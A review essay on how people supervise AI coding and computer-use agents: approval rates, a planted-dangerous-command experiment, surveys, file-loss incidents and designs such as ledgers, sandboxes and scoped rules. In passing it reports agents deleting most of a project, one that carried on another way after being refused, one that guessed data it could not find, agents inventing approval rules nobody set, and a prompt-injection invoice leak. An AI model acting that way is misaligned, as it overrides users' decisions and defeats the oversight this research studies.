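|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% | 100% |
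| Careless | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97% | 0% |

Both users refuse some harmless requests, perhaps because a command looks clumsy or they have changed their minds about the task. A third user who refused only the ten dangerous requests would have a 99% approval rate, so she would look more careless than either of them.

If people catch all ten dangerous requests instead of none, the approval rate falls by only one percentage point. A new model that writes tidier commands could easily change the rate by more than that.

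A high approval rate proves carelessness if dangerous requests are common enough. Users who approve 97% of requests refuse 30 in every 1,000. If 100 of those 1,000 were dangerous, users caught at most 30% of them, even if every request they refused was dangerous. But one dangerous request in ten would be extraordinary for a coding agent, and Anthropic says most of its permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

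To calculate a catch rate, somebody has to know which requests were dangerous, and the easiest way to know is to plant them.

### The planted command

To test whether people check what they approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

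Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. (Anthropic's automated review, which the company was about to make the standard setting, blocked 89% of the same commands.)

With so many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. It is less clear how well the experiment represents ordinary work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and Akhawe and Felt report that in earlier research many people ignored browser warnings because they felt safe in a laboratory. A programmer might look harder at a command that could delete her employer's database. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. A real dangerous command also tends to arise from the agent's work, so it looks more plausible than one inserted into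 the session. Nobody knows how large these opposing biases are.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether about 14% of people catch nearly every dangerous command or everyone catches about one in seven. This matters because a company could put its more careful people in charge of its riskiest systems only if some people are consistently better at catching these commands. But showing one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones is much closer to normal use than showing one every few minutes.

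Anthropic has a clear commercial interest in this result. It published the result in the same article that announced the new setting, which it says also lets Claude work for longer without interruption, and poor human review makes the setting look better. The article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how "clearly dangerous" they were.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the planted command. If it didn't, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Some of the decline could also reflect a reasonable decision to check less carefully, since all the earlier prompts had been harmless.

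Fatigue within the session can't be the main cause, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. The students in Vance and colleagues' app store had learned exactly which permissions to refuse, and they caught 87% of them at first. Anthropic's testers may have brought the habit of clicking "Allow" from earlier work, or trusted the agent, or seen no reason to protect a test environment.

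Anthropic also has some evidence from real work, where users had something to lose. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions that used manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was as serious as deleting rows from a live database. However, the figure applies only to flagged sessions, and some of the actions may have gone through under a standing rule, without a prompt.

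### What programmers say about themselves

Programmers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were, but many admit that they don't always read requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.) In a separate question, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

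Salerno and colleagues think the true share who have become less careful is probably higher, because people were reporting on themselves. For the same reason, the share who read carefully is probably lower than 47.7%. Their results hint at this problem with self-reports. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents were doing, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to talk about it at length, described their understanding as partial or absent.

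*Are You Sure?* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and behaviour. Although 75.9% of users said they checked the agent's work, the researchers describe the checking as superficial. One participant missed the risk alerts while concentrating on the task.

About three-quarters of respondents also said they checked more carefully when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is sensible, because someone who did it could approve thousands of routine commands unread and still catch most of the dangerous ones. But they would have to notice which requests were dangerous, and they won't if they have stopped looking at the screen.

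The interviews suggest several reasons why people stop checking requests. One programmer said there was "no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another thought that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to go faster. A third said that, with three hours to deliver some work, they read nothing and tested the result afterwards. The first complaint is about the number of requests, but the third programmer's deadline would apply even if the agent asked only once.

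A fourth interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that after a while it stopped asking and carried on another way. Agents often look for an alternative after a refusal, and the alternative may be acceptable, but this interviewee couldn't tell whether it was. A few experiences like that could lead to resignation.

The respondents were volunteers recruited through the researchers' own contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and similar channels. People with strong opinions about permission prompts may well have been more likely to respond. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to how programmers behave, but they show that reflexive approval is familiar to people who have no product to sell.

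### Turning the prompts off

An approval rate covers only the requests that users see, and many users have set their agents to ask less often. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run at least some shell commands without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

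Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed a program such as Python to run whatever the agent gave it, which is almost as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. It also says that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

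Approving a single command can lead to a broad rule. The security company UpGuard explains that a rule saves the user effort only if it covers similar commands as well as identical ones. Claude may therefore suggest a rule that lets it fetch any web address or run any Python script. A user might read one harmless script, choose "don't ask again", and so approve every script the agent writes afterwards.

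People may turn the prompts off for reasons other than fatigue. New users let the agent run entirely without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom, according to *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study. Experienced users may have come to trust the agent, or they may have tired of the prompts. Turning prompts off can also be reasonable when the agent works on a disposable copy of the project, where it can do little damage. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

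The settings data make the rise from 93% to 97% harder to interpret. People presumably write rules for the commands they see most, so the remaining prompts should be less routine. Users might be expected to refuse a larger share of those, but they refused a smaller one. Newer models may make fewer requests worth refusing, users may have become less careful, or the two figures may count different things. Anthropic doesn't explain the change.

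### When nobody stops the agent

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most described agents that had overwritten, deleted or leaked something, and the rest described flaws that could lead to harm. In 105 of the reports, a failure of user review was one of the causes.

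In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, so nobody saw a request. One programmer disabled the delete protection in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

In 31 reports, a few of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt didn't contain enough information for the user to decide. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine because programmers use that command to install software, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Even a user who read the request carefully might not know what she was allowing.

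The reports are therefore better evidence that people turn prompts off, or can't understand them, than that people click through clear warnings. They also can't show how often this happens, because someone who loses a year of photographs is probably more likely to write about it online than someone who refuses a bad command and carries on working. User review was the least common of the three sources of failure in the study, behind the model's own mistakes, which contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software around the model, which contributed to 218.

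But the reports do show how much damage a missed request can do. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks caused damage that nobody could fully undo. Checking therefore matters more than the rarity of dangerous commands would suggest.

### Why catch rates differ so much

People caught far more than 13.6% in other studies. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the 34 people who were asked to approve each action separately blocked 59.6% of an agent's overreach. People who saw an ordinary approval prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment refused 45% of unsafe requests.

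The highest figure comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, written by the game's developer, reports on more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions.

| Study | Who decided | Requests each | Unsafe requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Varied, sometimes over 50 | One per person | 13.6% |
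| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 12 | 50% | 45.0% |
| Yan | 34 people from outside the software industry | 18 | 39% | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | Players of a browser game | About 10 per run | About 34% | About 66% |

The clearest difference is how much danger people had reason to expect. In the three studies with higher catch rates, at least a third of the requests were unsafe, so anyone paying attention would soon have realised that the agent needed watching. The game also warned its players about threats. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw only harmless requests until the planted one.

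Whether people expect a dangerous command seems to matter more than whether they can recognise one. Players of the game, who were looking for dangerous commands, missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as one that deletes everything on the disk. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of commands that the company also calls clearly dangerous. The people and commands differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is so wide that an inability to recognise dangerous commands probably doesn't explain most of it.

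The content of the request matters too. Players most often missed the command "npm run analyze", which they approved 64.7% of the time. The name sounds harmless, but the command runs a script stored in the project, and in the game that script sent data to an outside address. A log just above the prompt showed this, but apparently few players read it. Players missed 52.5% of threats hidden behind a script name like this one, compared with 28.4% of the game's other attempts to send out data or run hostile code.

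Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had a harder problem, because many of the unsafe requests were violations that built up over several steps, and the ordinary prompt didn't show the earlier ones. They spent a median of 16 seconds on each decision, so they were hardly approving by reflex, but they still approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Missing information probably explains their low catch rate more than inattention does.

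Studies also disagree about what a user ought to refuse. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't call for it. Of the people asked to approve each action separately, 20.6% let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 88.2% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Many of those who allowed the call may have read the request and thought it helpful. Leaving out the airport call raises the catch rate from about 60% to 68%. So a catch rate partly measures whether people agree with the researcher about what counts as overreach, and this matters more for a request involving travel insurance than for a command that wipes a disk.

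A person can also catch every threat by refusing everything. In the game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. At work, that much suspicion would stall the agent, and people probably wouldn't keep it up. The two academic studies have less of this problem, because Yan's participants let 94.1% of the required actions through and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 91.7% of the harmless requests.

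Session length may explain some of the rest. The three studies with higher catch rates asked people for at most about 20 decisions at a time. Even in the game, players missed more threats towards the end of a run, though they were also running out of time.

Yan's participants had no professional software background, yet they caught over four times as large a share as Anthropic's testers. The difference probably comes from the task rather than their inexperience. They judged plainly worded actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, encountered overreach often, and finished in about 11 minutes.

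Despite its sponsor, Anthropic's experiment is the closest of the four to the situation of a programmer who works all day with an agent that rarely does anything dangerous. It is a poor guide to how someone would respond to an agent that asks twice a week whether to make a payment.

### Evidence from code review

No independent team appears to have published an experiment with the same design as Anthropic's. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) readily accepted that confirmation fatigue is real, but asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting prompt injection.

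The nearest independent evidence from real work concerns code review. When an agent proposes changes to a shared program, a member of the project reads them and approves them, comments, or asks for changes. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on particular lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

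These reviewers were far from rubber-stamping, since most of their reviews ended in comments or requests for changes. They were judging finished work in a project they helped to run, which is more like reviewing a plan than approving a command. The drift towards approval is still worth taking seriously, because it was associated more with each reviewer's experience than with the passage of time. The same projects did not become more lenient towards code written by people, and the agents' proposals had not become shorter.

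Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points to habituation, because reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. I don't find this convincing. A comment usually records something the reviewer wants to discuss or change, so better code would attract fewer comments even from a reviewer who read every line. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a further analysis of the same data, looked for signs of declining effort in the wording of the comments and found a weak signal, partly because half of the comments were 11 words or shorter.

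All the agents received updates during the period, so their code may well have improved. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that the rise in approvals could be entirely rational if the code did improve.

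## Can a better-designed request get people to check?

A better-designed request can help people catch more unsafe actions, mainly by showing facts that ordinary permission prompts leave out. The evidence comes from short experiments in which people had good reason to be alert, so it doesn't show that any design keeps people checking after hundreds of requests.

A design that helps people who read carefully but lack the facts may not help people who hardly look at the screen. Most of Anthropic's testers were probably in the second group.

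### Showing what an action would complete

In the invoice case, the user told the agent to send the auditor only summary totals, but the agent later asked to send a file that contained raw invoice rows. Hossain and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen for requests like this, around four principles.

The screen repeats the user's instruction word for word, so she doesn't have to remember it. It shows the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a record of what the agent did, and the software checks again if any of these change after she has looked. A statement just above the buttons describes what the action would do in combination with earlier steps. In this case, the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and sending it would pass them to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind that statement and see any gaps in the record. The statement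 doesn't call the request a violation, so she still has to compare it with her instruction.

To test the screen, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in all. The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action, and the second interface added the exact details of the tool call. The third also showed the user's instruction and a full log of the agent's steps in time order. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant ones.

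| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 |

The catch rate rose from 45.0% with the conventional prompt to 75.8% with the ledger. Approvals of unsafe requests fell by 31 percentage points while approvals of harmless ones fell by only six, so people weren't just refusing more of everything.

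Nearly three-quarters of the improvement came from giving people the facts, rather than from arranging them. The further gain from log to ledger is much less certain. After adjusting for the kind of task, its length and the order of the requests, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. So the ledger may be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals, though it saved about five seconds per decision. The benefit of the extra facts is probably real, because an interval of similar width around the 22.5-point fall from the conventional prompt to the log would exclude zero. But the researchers did not preregister their analysis, and they don't say whether they assigned people to the interfaces at random.

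The ledger seemed to help about as much with local violations, which are visible in the request itself, as with cumulative ones. It didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with either screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

### Would it work on an ordinary day?

The ledger took about twice as long per decision as the conventional prompt. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, one of them dangerous, and the user behaves as the volunteers did. Switching from the conventional prompt to the ledger raises her chance of catching the dangerous request from 45% to 76%. It also adds nearly five hours of reading and leads her to refuse about 58 more harmless requests. That may be worthwhile for payments to new suppliers, but not for commands that list the files in a folder. The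 ledger is best kept for the few requests that could do serious damage.

She probably wouldn't behave as the volunteers did, either, because every other request they saw was unsafe. They also saw only twelve requests in about 20 minutes, which can't show whether people would still read the statement after a month.

The tasks themselves may have helped too. They involved email, calendars, documents and purchasing, where most people understand exact details such as a recipient's name. Exact details help less in programming, where, as Zhong and colleagues found, a prompt can show the exact command but not what it will do to the user's files.

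The volunteers also saw only correct statements, whereas a real product would have to work out the consequences itself. In a separate test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues' software flagged 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 51 of 80 when part of the record was missing. If the software misses a connection, the user sees nothing alarming. The researchers want to find out whether people would notice deliberately wrong statements, and there is some reason to think many wouldn't.

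### Clearer displays and false confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

The first used the agent's normal record, a long list of its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three people noticed.

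The second study tried three ways of summarising the record. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flow chart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, but an outline of sensible steps doesn't show whether the agent carried out one of them badly.

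For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display, with coloured marks for each requirement and links to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one, and half of the answers were wrong. When people found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. But they judged only slightly more answers correctly with the new display, 77% compared with 73%, a difference of two answers out of 48. The averages reported by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

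People did feel surer about those mistakes, with their confidence rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. There were so few mistakes that the size of the increase is very uncertain and could be close to zero. The result is still worrying because someone who feels sure has less reason to look again.

The display's green ticks came from the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a tick. Hossain and colleagues found, more encouragingly, that people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely with the ledger than with any other interface. The results may differ because the ledger relied on an independent record and was always right in the experiment. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because one asked people to approve actions and the other asked them to judge finished answers. But both fit the idea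 that people trust a clear display, and that this trust helps them only when the display is correct.

Getting people to check more is not enough either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, participants ran tests and inspected results but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more faults on some than on others.

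### When should the agent ask?

An agent can ask people to approve its plan, each action, or its work so far at a few points. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, a far higher share than of its individual actions. Changing course at the planning stage also takes almost no effort.

But approving a plan doesn't cover what the agent learns later. The user in the invoice case would have approved a plan to add up the invoices and send the totals, because the agent hadn't yet read the planted instructions. Ordinary mistakes raise a similar problem because, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out, many of an agent's assumptions arise at moments that nobody can predict during planning. A plan can reduce later questions, but it can't safely replace asking the user before an irreversible step.

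Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested checks during a task. Suppose an agent adds eight items to a shopping cart, spends 20 seconds on each, and gets each one right 87.5% of the time. It has about a 34% chance of getting all eight right. Now suppose it makes a mistake at step two that affects every later step. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user checks after step four, it has to redo three steps, which takes 60 seconds.

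Every check also takes time, so checking after each step would be wasteful. For each point where the next check could go, Zhou and colleagues' model adds the time the user needs to confirm the work to the expected time spent finding the first wrong step and redoing the work from there. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected total.

In the experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the model's schedule cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred it. Almost all of the saving came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. The schedule made hardly any difference when errors came in the middle, and it made tasks 4.5% longer when they came late.

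This is good evidence about efficiency but much weaker evidence about safety, because the researchers measured time rather than the share of errors people caught, and six of each person's seven trials contained an error. They also assume that a user who checks will always notice a mistake, and that the agent can fix it by redoing the work. Neither is true of an agent that deletes the only copy of a file. Under their model, users get fewer requests to check as the agent becomes more accurate, which is sensible for a shopping cart but dangerous for rare mistakes that nobody can undo. Zhou and colleagues recognise this, and suggest accounting for money and risk in the model and studying compulsory checks before high-stakes actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a conceptual paper with no user data, likewise argues that a person has meaningful control only if she gets the right evidence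 before the consequential change.

Users may also want the agent to stop at a different point than designers choose. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched agents use websites with manipulative designs. OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as placing an order, but it chose among several valid options by itself, which frustrated participants. An agent that asks whether to pay for a flight has already chosen the flight. With supervision, people fell for the manipulation less often in 14 of 16 tasks. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, so they could miss things they might have seen when browsing themselves.

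When the agent stops to ask permission, users may need more choices than "allow" and "deny". Several people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to suggest an alternative. Salerno and colleagues propose letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. This would help the programmer whose agent stopped asking after several refusals and carried on another way. Neither team tested these additional options.

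### Cutting out pointless questions

Some requests shouldn't reach the user because the action needs no approval. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found one cause of these requests and an easy remedy.

An agent that works for a long time runs out of room for its history, so it writes a summary and continues from that. Chu found that a small share of these summaries contained permission rules that nobody had made. Often the agent had guessed earlier that an ordinary action, such as publishing a page, might need approval, and then recorded the guess as a requirement in the summary. A likely source of these guesses was a vague sentence in the developer's standing instructions, "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with "Only actions that the rules or the user's request say need approval require it." The table shows in how many runs the agent asked for approval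 at least once.

| Tasks | Runs with each sentence | Asked when no approval was needed | Asked when approval was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development tasks | 1,920 | 278 with the vague sentence, 112 with the accurate one | 1,030 and 1,015 |
| New tasks | 3,840 | 485 and 178 | 2,205 and 2,199 |

The number of runs with unnecessary requests fell by about 60%, while the number with necessary requests barely changed. On the new tasks, the number of runs with an unauthorised action rose from 244 to 260, a difference that chance could easily explain. The benefit depended heavily on the model. On the new tasks, one model almost stopped making unnecessary requests, while the other still made them more than half as often as before.

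Chu tested two small open models on made-up tasks in which the rules or the user's request named every action that needed approval. People rarely state their wishes so completely. When no one has written down that an action needs approval, the accurate sentence might discourage an agent from asking about something the user would have wanted to decide, a possibility Chu didn't test.

Even so, removing pointless requests is an attractive remedy because it demands nothing of the user. It also raises the share of requests that deserve her attention, which makes checking more worthwhile. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly finds, in a model of a reviewer who gets tired, that sending her too many requests can make the system less safe. An attacker could exploit this by flooding her with requests. But reducing the burden doesn't guarantee good decisions. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote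 rules in advance blocked less overreach than people who approved each action.

### Reversibility, unexpected requests and delay

Designers have proposed several other changes to permission prompts, based mainly on argument and on what users say they want. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing more clearly whether an action can be undone, which would help users focus their effort where a mistake would do the most harm. But the software often can't determine this. For example, a deleted file may or may not have a backup.

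Making the action reversible is better than adding a label. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and recycle bins where possible. If a deleted folder stays in a recycle bin for a month, a user who approved the deletion without reading the prompt loses a few minutes instead of a year's work. This is the only proposal here that still protects someone who has stopped paying attention. It does little against data leaks, because nobody can take back a file that a stranger has read.

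*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by reversibility and possible damage to decide which ones to refer to a person. It warns that overly coarse categories will block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain.

Another idea is to mark requests that don't seem to fit the task. Most of the programmers in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they already checked unexpected requests more carefully, so a mark could help them see which requests to check. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the software marks 90% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones. Only about one marked request in 56 would be dangerous, but that is still far above the one in 290 at which checking became worthwhile for the user in the earlier example, who loses a minute's concentration each time. However, she might stop reading unmarked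 requests altogether, and the software would probably fail to mark the request involving the invoice file, since she had asked for something to be sent to the auditor.

Finally, a prompt could make people wait or do something before they can approve. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiments with software warnings, attention-forcing designs helped people notice important details. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest studying similar "cognitive forcing functions" for agents, which make people think before they accept a machine's answer. A pause might well have helped Anthropic's testers, who had a clearly dangerous command in front of them. It would probably do little for people who lack the facts, like Hossain and colleagues' volunteers who saw the conventional prompt.

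## Can standing rules and narrower permissions replace repeated asking?

Standing rules and narrower permissions can replace many routine requests, but they leave the harder decisions to people, who don't necessarily decide better when they are asked less often. In Yan's experiment, people who set their own rules saw far fewer requests than people who approved every action, but they allowed more overreach.

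### What phone designers tried first

Phone designers faced this problem long before agent designers did. In 2012 Android listed up to 124 permissions before an app was installed, while Apple's iOS asked about only two, interrupting users as apps ran. In *How to Ask For Permission*, Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012) argued that most systems wrongly used one method for every permission. They reasoned that because attention is scarce, a phone should use it only for permissions with severe consequences, and should avoid interrupting people in the middle of something else.

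Their procedure for choosing a method is a short series of questions. If the user can easily undo the action, or if the worst an app could do is annoy her, the phone grants the permission without asking. It keeps a record, so a user whose wallpaper changes can see which app changed it and change it back. If she starts the action herself, or can adjust it before it happens, an ordinary control is enough. Picking three photos from an album, for example, gives the app only those three. The remaining permissions need a prompt, unless the user won't be there to answer it. An app that wipes a stolen phone can't prompt the owner, who no longer has it, so it has to get permission at installation, which the researchers considered the worst method.

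Felt and colleagues sorted 83 phone permissions in this way. The phone could grant 55% of them without asking, ordinary controls could handle 23%, 16% needed a prompt, and 6% needed approval at installation. For 20 popular iPhone apps, they calculated that a user would see an average of one prompt for every four apps. They didn't test whether people would read the remaining prompts more carefully.

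In *User-Driven Access Control*, also from 2012, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues built a working system around the idea of ordinary controls. An app leaves a space on its screen, and the operating system draws a camera button there. When the user presses the button, the system takes a photo and gives the app that photo. Pressing the button grants permission, so the user never sees a separate question. The app can't press the button itself or cover it with a misleading label. The button works only after it has been fully visible in one place for a fifth of a second, so an app can't make it appear just as the user is about to tap something else.

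This matches what people expect. In a survey of 186 people, most thought that an app could not, and should not be able to, use the camera until they pressed the relevant button. It would also suit most apps. Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps and found that 91 needed the camera, location and similar resources only in direct response to something the user did. An app that automatically texts people whose calls the user missed is an exception, because the user does nothing at the moment it acts.

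Agents mostly resemble that last app. People use an agent to press buttons for them, which leaves few presses of their own to treat as permission. The idea could still work at the start or end of a task. A user who drags four invoices into a chat window gives the agent access to those four files and not the whole disk. If the agent only drafts an email, the user gives permission to send it by pressing "Send".

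### Predicting what the user would say

Android later began to ask the first time an app wanted a type of data and to apply the answer from then on, in effect making it a standing rule. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, tested how well the first answer fitted later requests. They modified the phones of 131 people for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone asked whether the user would have allowed something an app had just done. Asking every time was impractical because apps requested sensitive data roughly every six seconds.

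People wanted to refuse 60% of the requests they were asked about. For the typical participant, the first answer matched later ones 85% of the time, but the rate differed widely between two groups. Just over half of the participants allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, so their first answers matched later ones 93% of the time. The other 47% took account of circumstances, such as whether the app was on the screen. For example, someone may be happy for a map app to know her location while she looks at the map, but object if it checks again at midnight when the app is off the screen. In this group, first answers matched later ones only 64% of the time.

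The researchers then trained a model on people's earlier answers and on circumstances such as the type of data and whether the app was visible. The phone would act on confident predictions and prompt the user otherwise. They report that the model predicted people's decisions correctly 96.8% of the time. A later paper, *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, describes a version built into Android.

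That is a large improvement on using the first answer, but the model learns to predict the user's answers, which may be careless. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. A model that always predicted "allow" would match their answers 93% of the time but have a catch rate of zero. The phone study partly avoided this problem because its participants refused so often, though they knew that refusing would not block anything. Wijesekera and colleagues also assumed that no app would try to manipulate the model, which is risky to assume for an agent that reads emails from strangers.

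### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment in which a program can act freely but has little or no access to anything outside it. Phones and browsers already isolate apps and websites from one another in this way. A sandbox for a coding agent might contain only a copy of one project. The agent can edit, delete and run anything inside it, and has to ask only when it needs something from outside, such as a file in another folder or an internet connection. Claude Code and Codex both offer sandboxes.

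The main advantage of a sandbox is that nobody has to work out what each command will do. If "python3 setup.py" runs in a sandbox with no internet connection, the programmer hardly needs to know what is in the file, because the worst it should be able to do is ruin a copy of her files. She decides once what to put in the sandbox instead of making hundreds of decisions about individual commands.

A sandbox is much less useful when the task requires acting outside it. In the invoice case, the user would have to put the invoices in the sandbox and let the agent email the auditor, which is all the access the leak requires. The same is true of most of the Lisbon errand, since an agent can't book a real flight inside a sealed sandbox.

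Sandboxes can also fail. Roesner and colleagues collected 631 publicly known security flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Of these, 61% of Chrome's and 71% of Firefox's were memory errors or other flaws that could defeat the browser's isolation. Those figures date from 2012 and concern browsers, but they are a good reason not to put anything irreplaceable in a sandbox with an agent.

### Rules with boundaries

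Where a sandbox isn't practical, a standing rule can permit some actions and require a prompt for others. Its usefulness depends on which actions it permits. "Always allow" often applies to a whole tool, so a user who chooses it for one file search permits all future file searches.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, present a program called ConLeash that draws narrower lines. It sits between an agent and the tools it reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. ConLeash describes every tool call in four parts:

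- **Input:** where the information comes from, such as one file, a folder or the whole disk.
- **Destination:** where it goes, such as the agent's own working memory or an address on the internet.
- **Sensitivity:** whether the data comes from something marked as sensitive.
- **Effect:** whether the call reads, writes, deletes or runs code.

An approved boundary has the same four parts, and it covers a new call only if the call's input, destination, sensitivity and effect are each no broader than the boundary's. A call inside the boundary proceeds without a prompt. If any part falls outside, ConLeash prompts the user and offers her several boundaries of different widths, and the one she chooses becomes a new standing rule. She can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, and ConLeash blocks any call it identifies as breaking one, whatever else she has allowed.

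Suppose a saleswoman asks an agent to reply to a customer's enquiry about a product. At the start she types, "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". Then:

1. The agent asks to search for prices. ConLeash offers to allow searches of the current file only or of the whole folder /project/sales/, and she chooses the folder.
2. The agent searches the same folder several more times, and no prompt appears.
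3. The agent tries to search /home/, which contains her other files. The tool and the effect are the same as before, but the input is broader, so ConLeash asks her.
4. She allows it. The agent finds a sensitive file, compresses it into an archive and tries to email the archive to the customer. ConLeash has carried the "sensitive" mark over from the file to the archive, so it applies her prohibition and blocks the email without asking.

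If she had chosen "always allow" for the search tool in the first step, the third step would have gone through without her seeing it, and the fourth would have too if she had also chosen "always allow" for email.

The saleswoman's approval in step four was a mistake, but the prohibition overrode it. This is a strength of the design, because she wrote the prohibition while thinking about what she wanted to protect, and it still applied later when she was no longer thinking about that.

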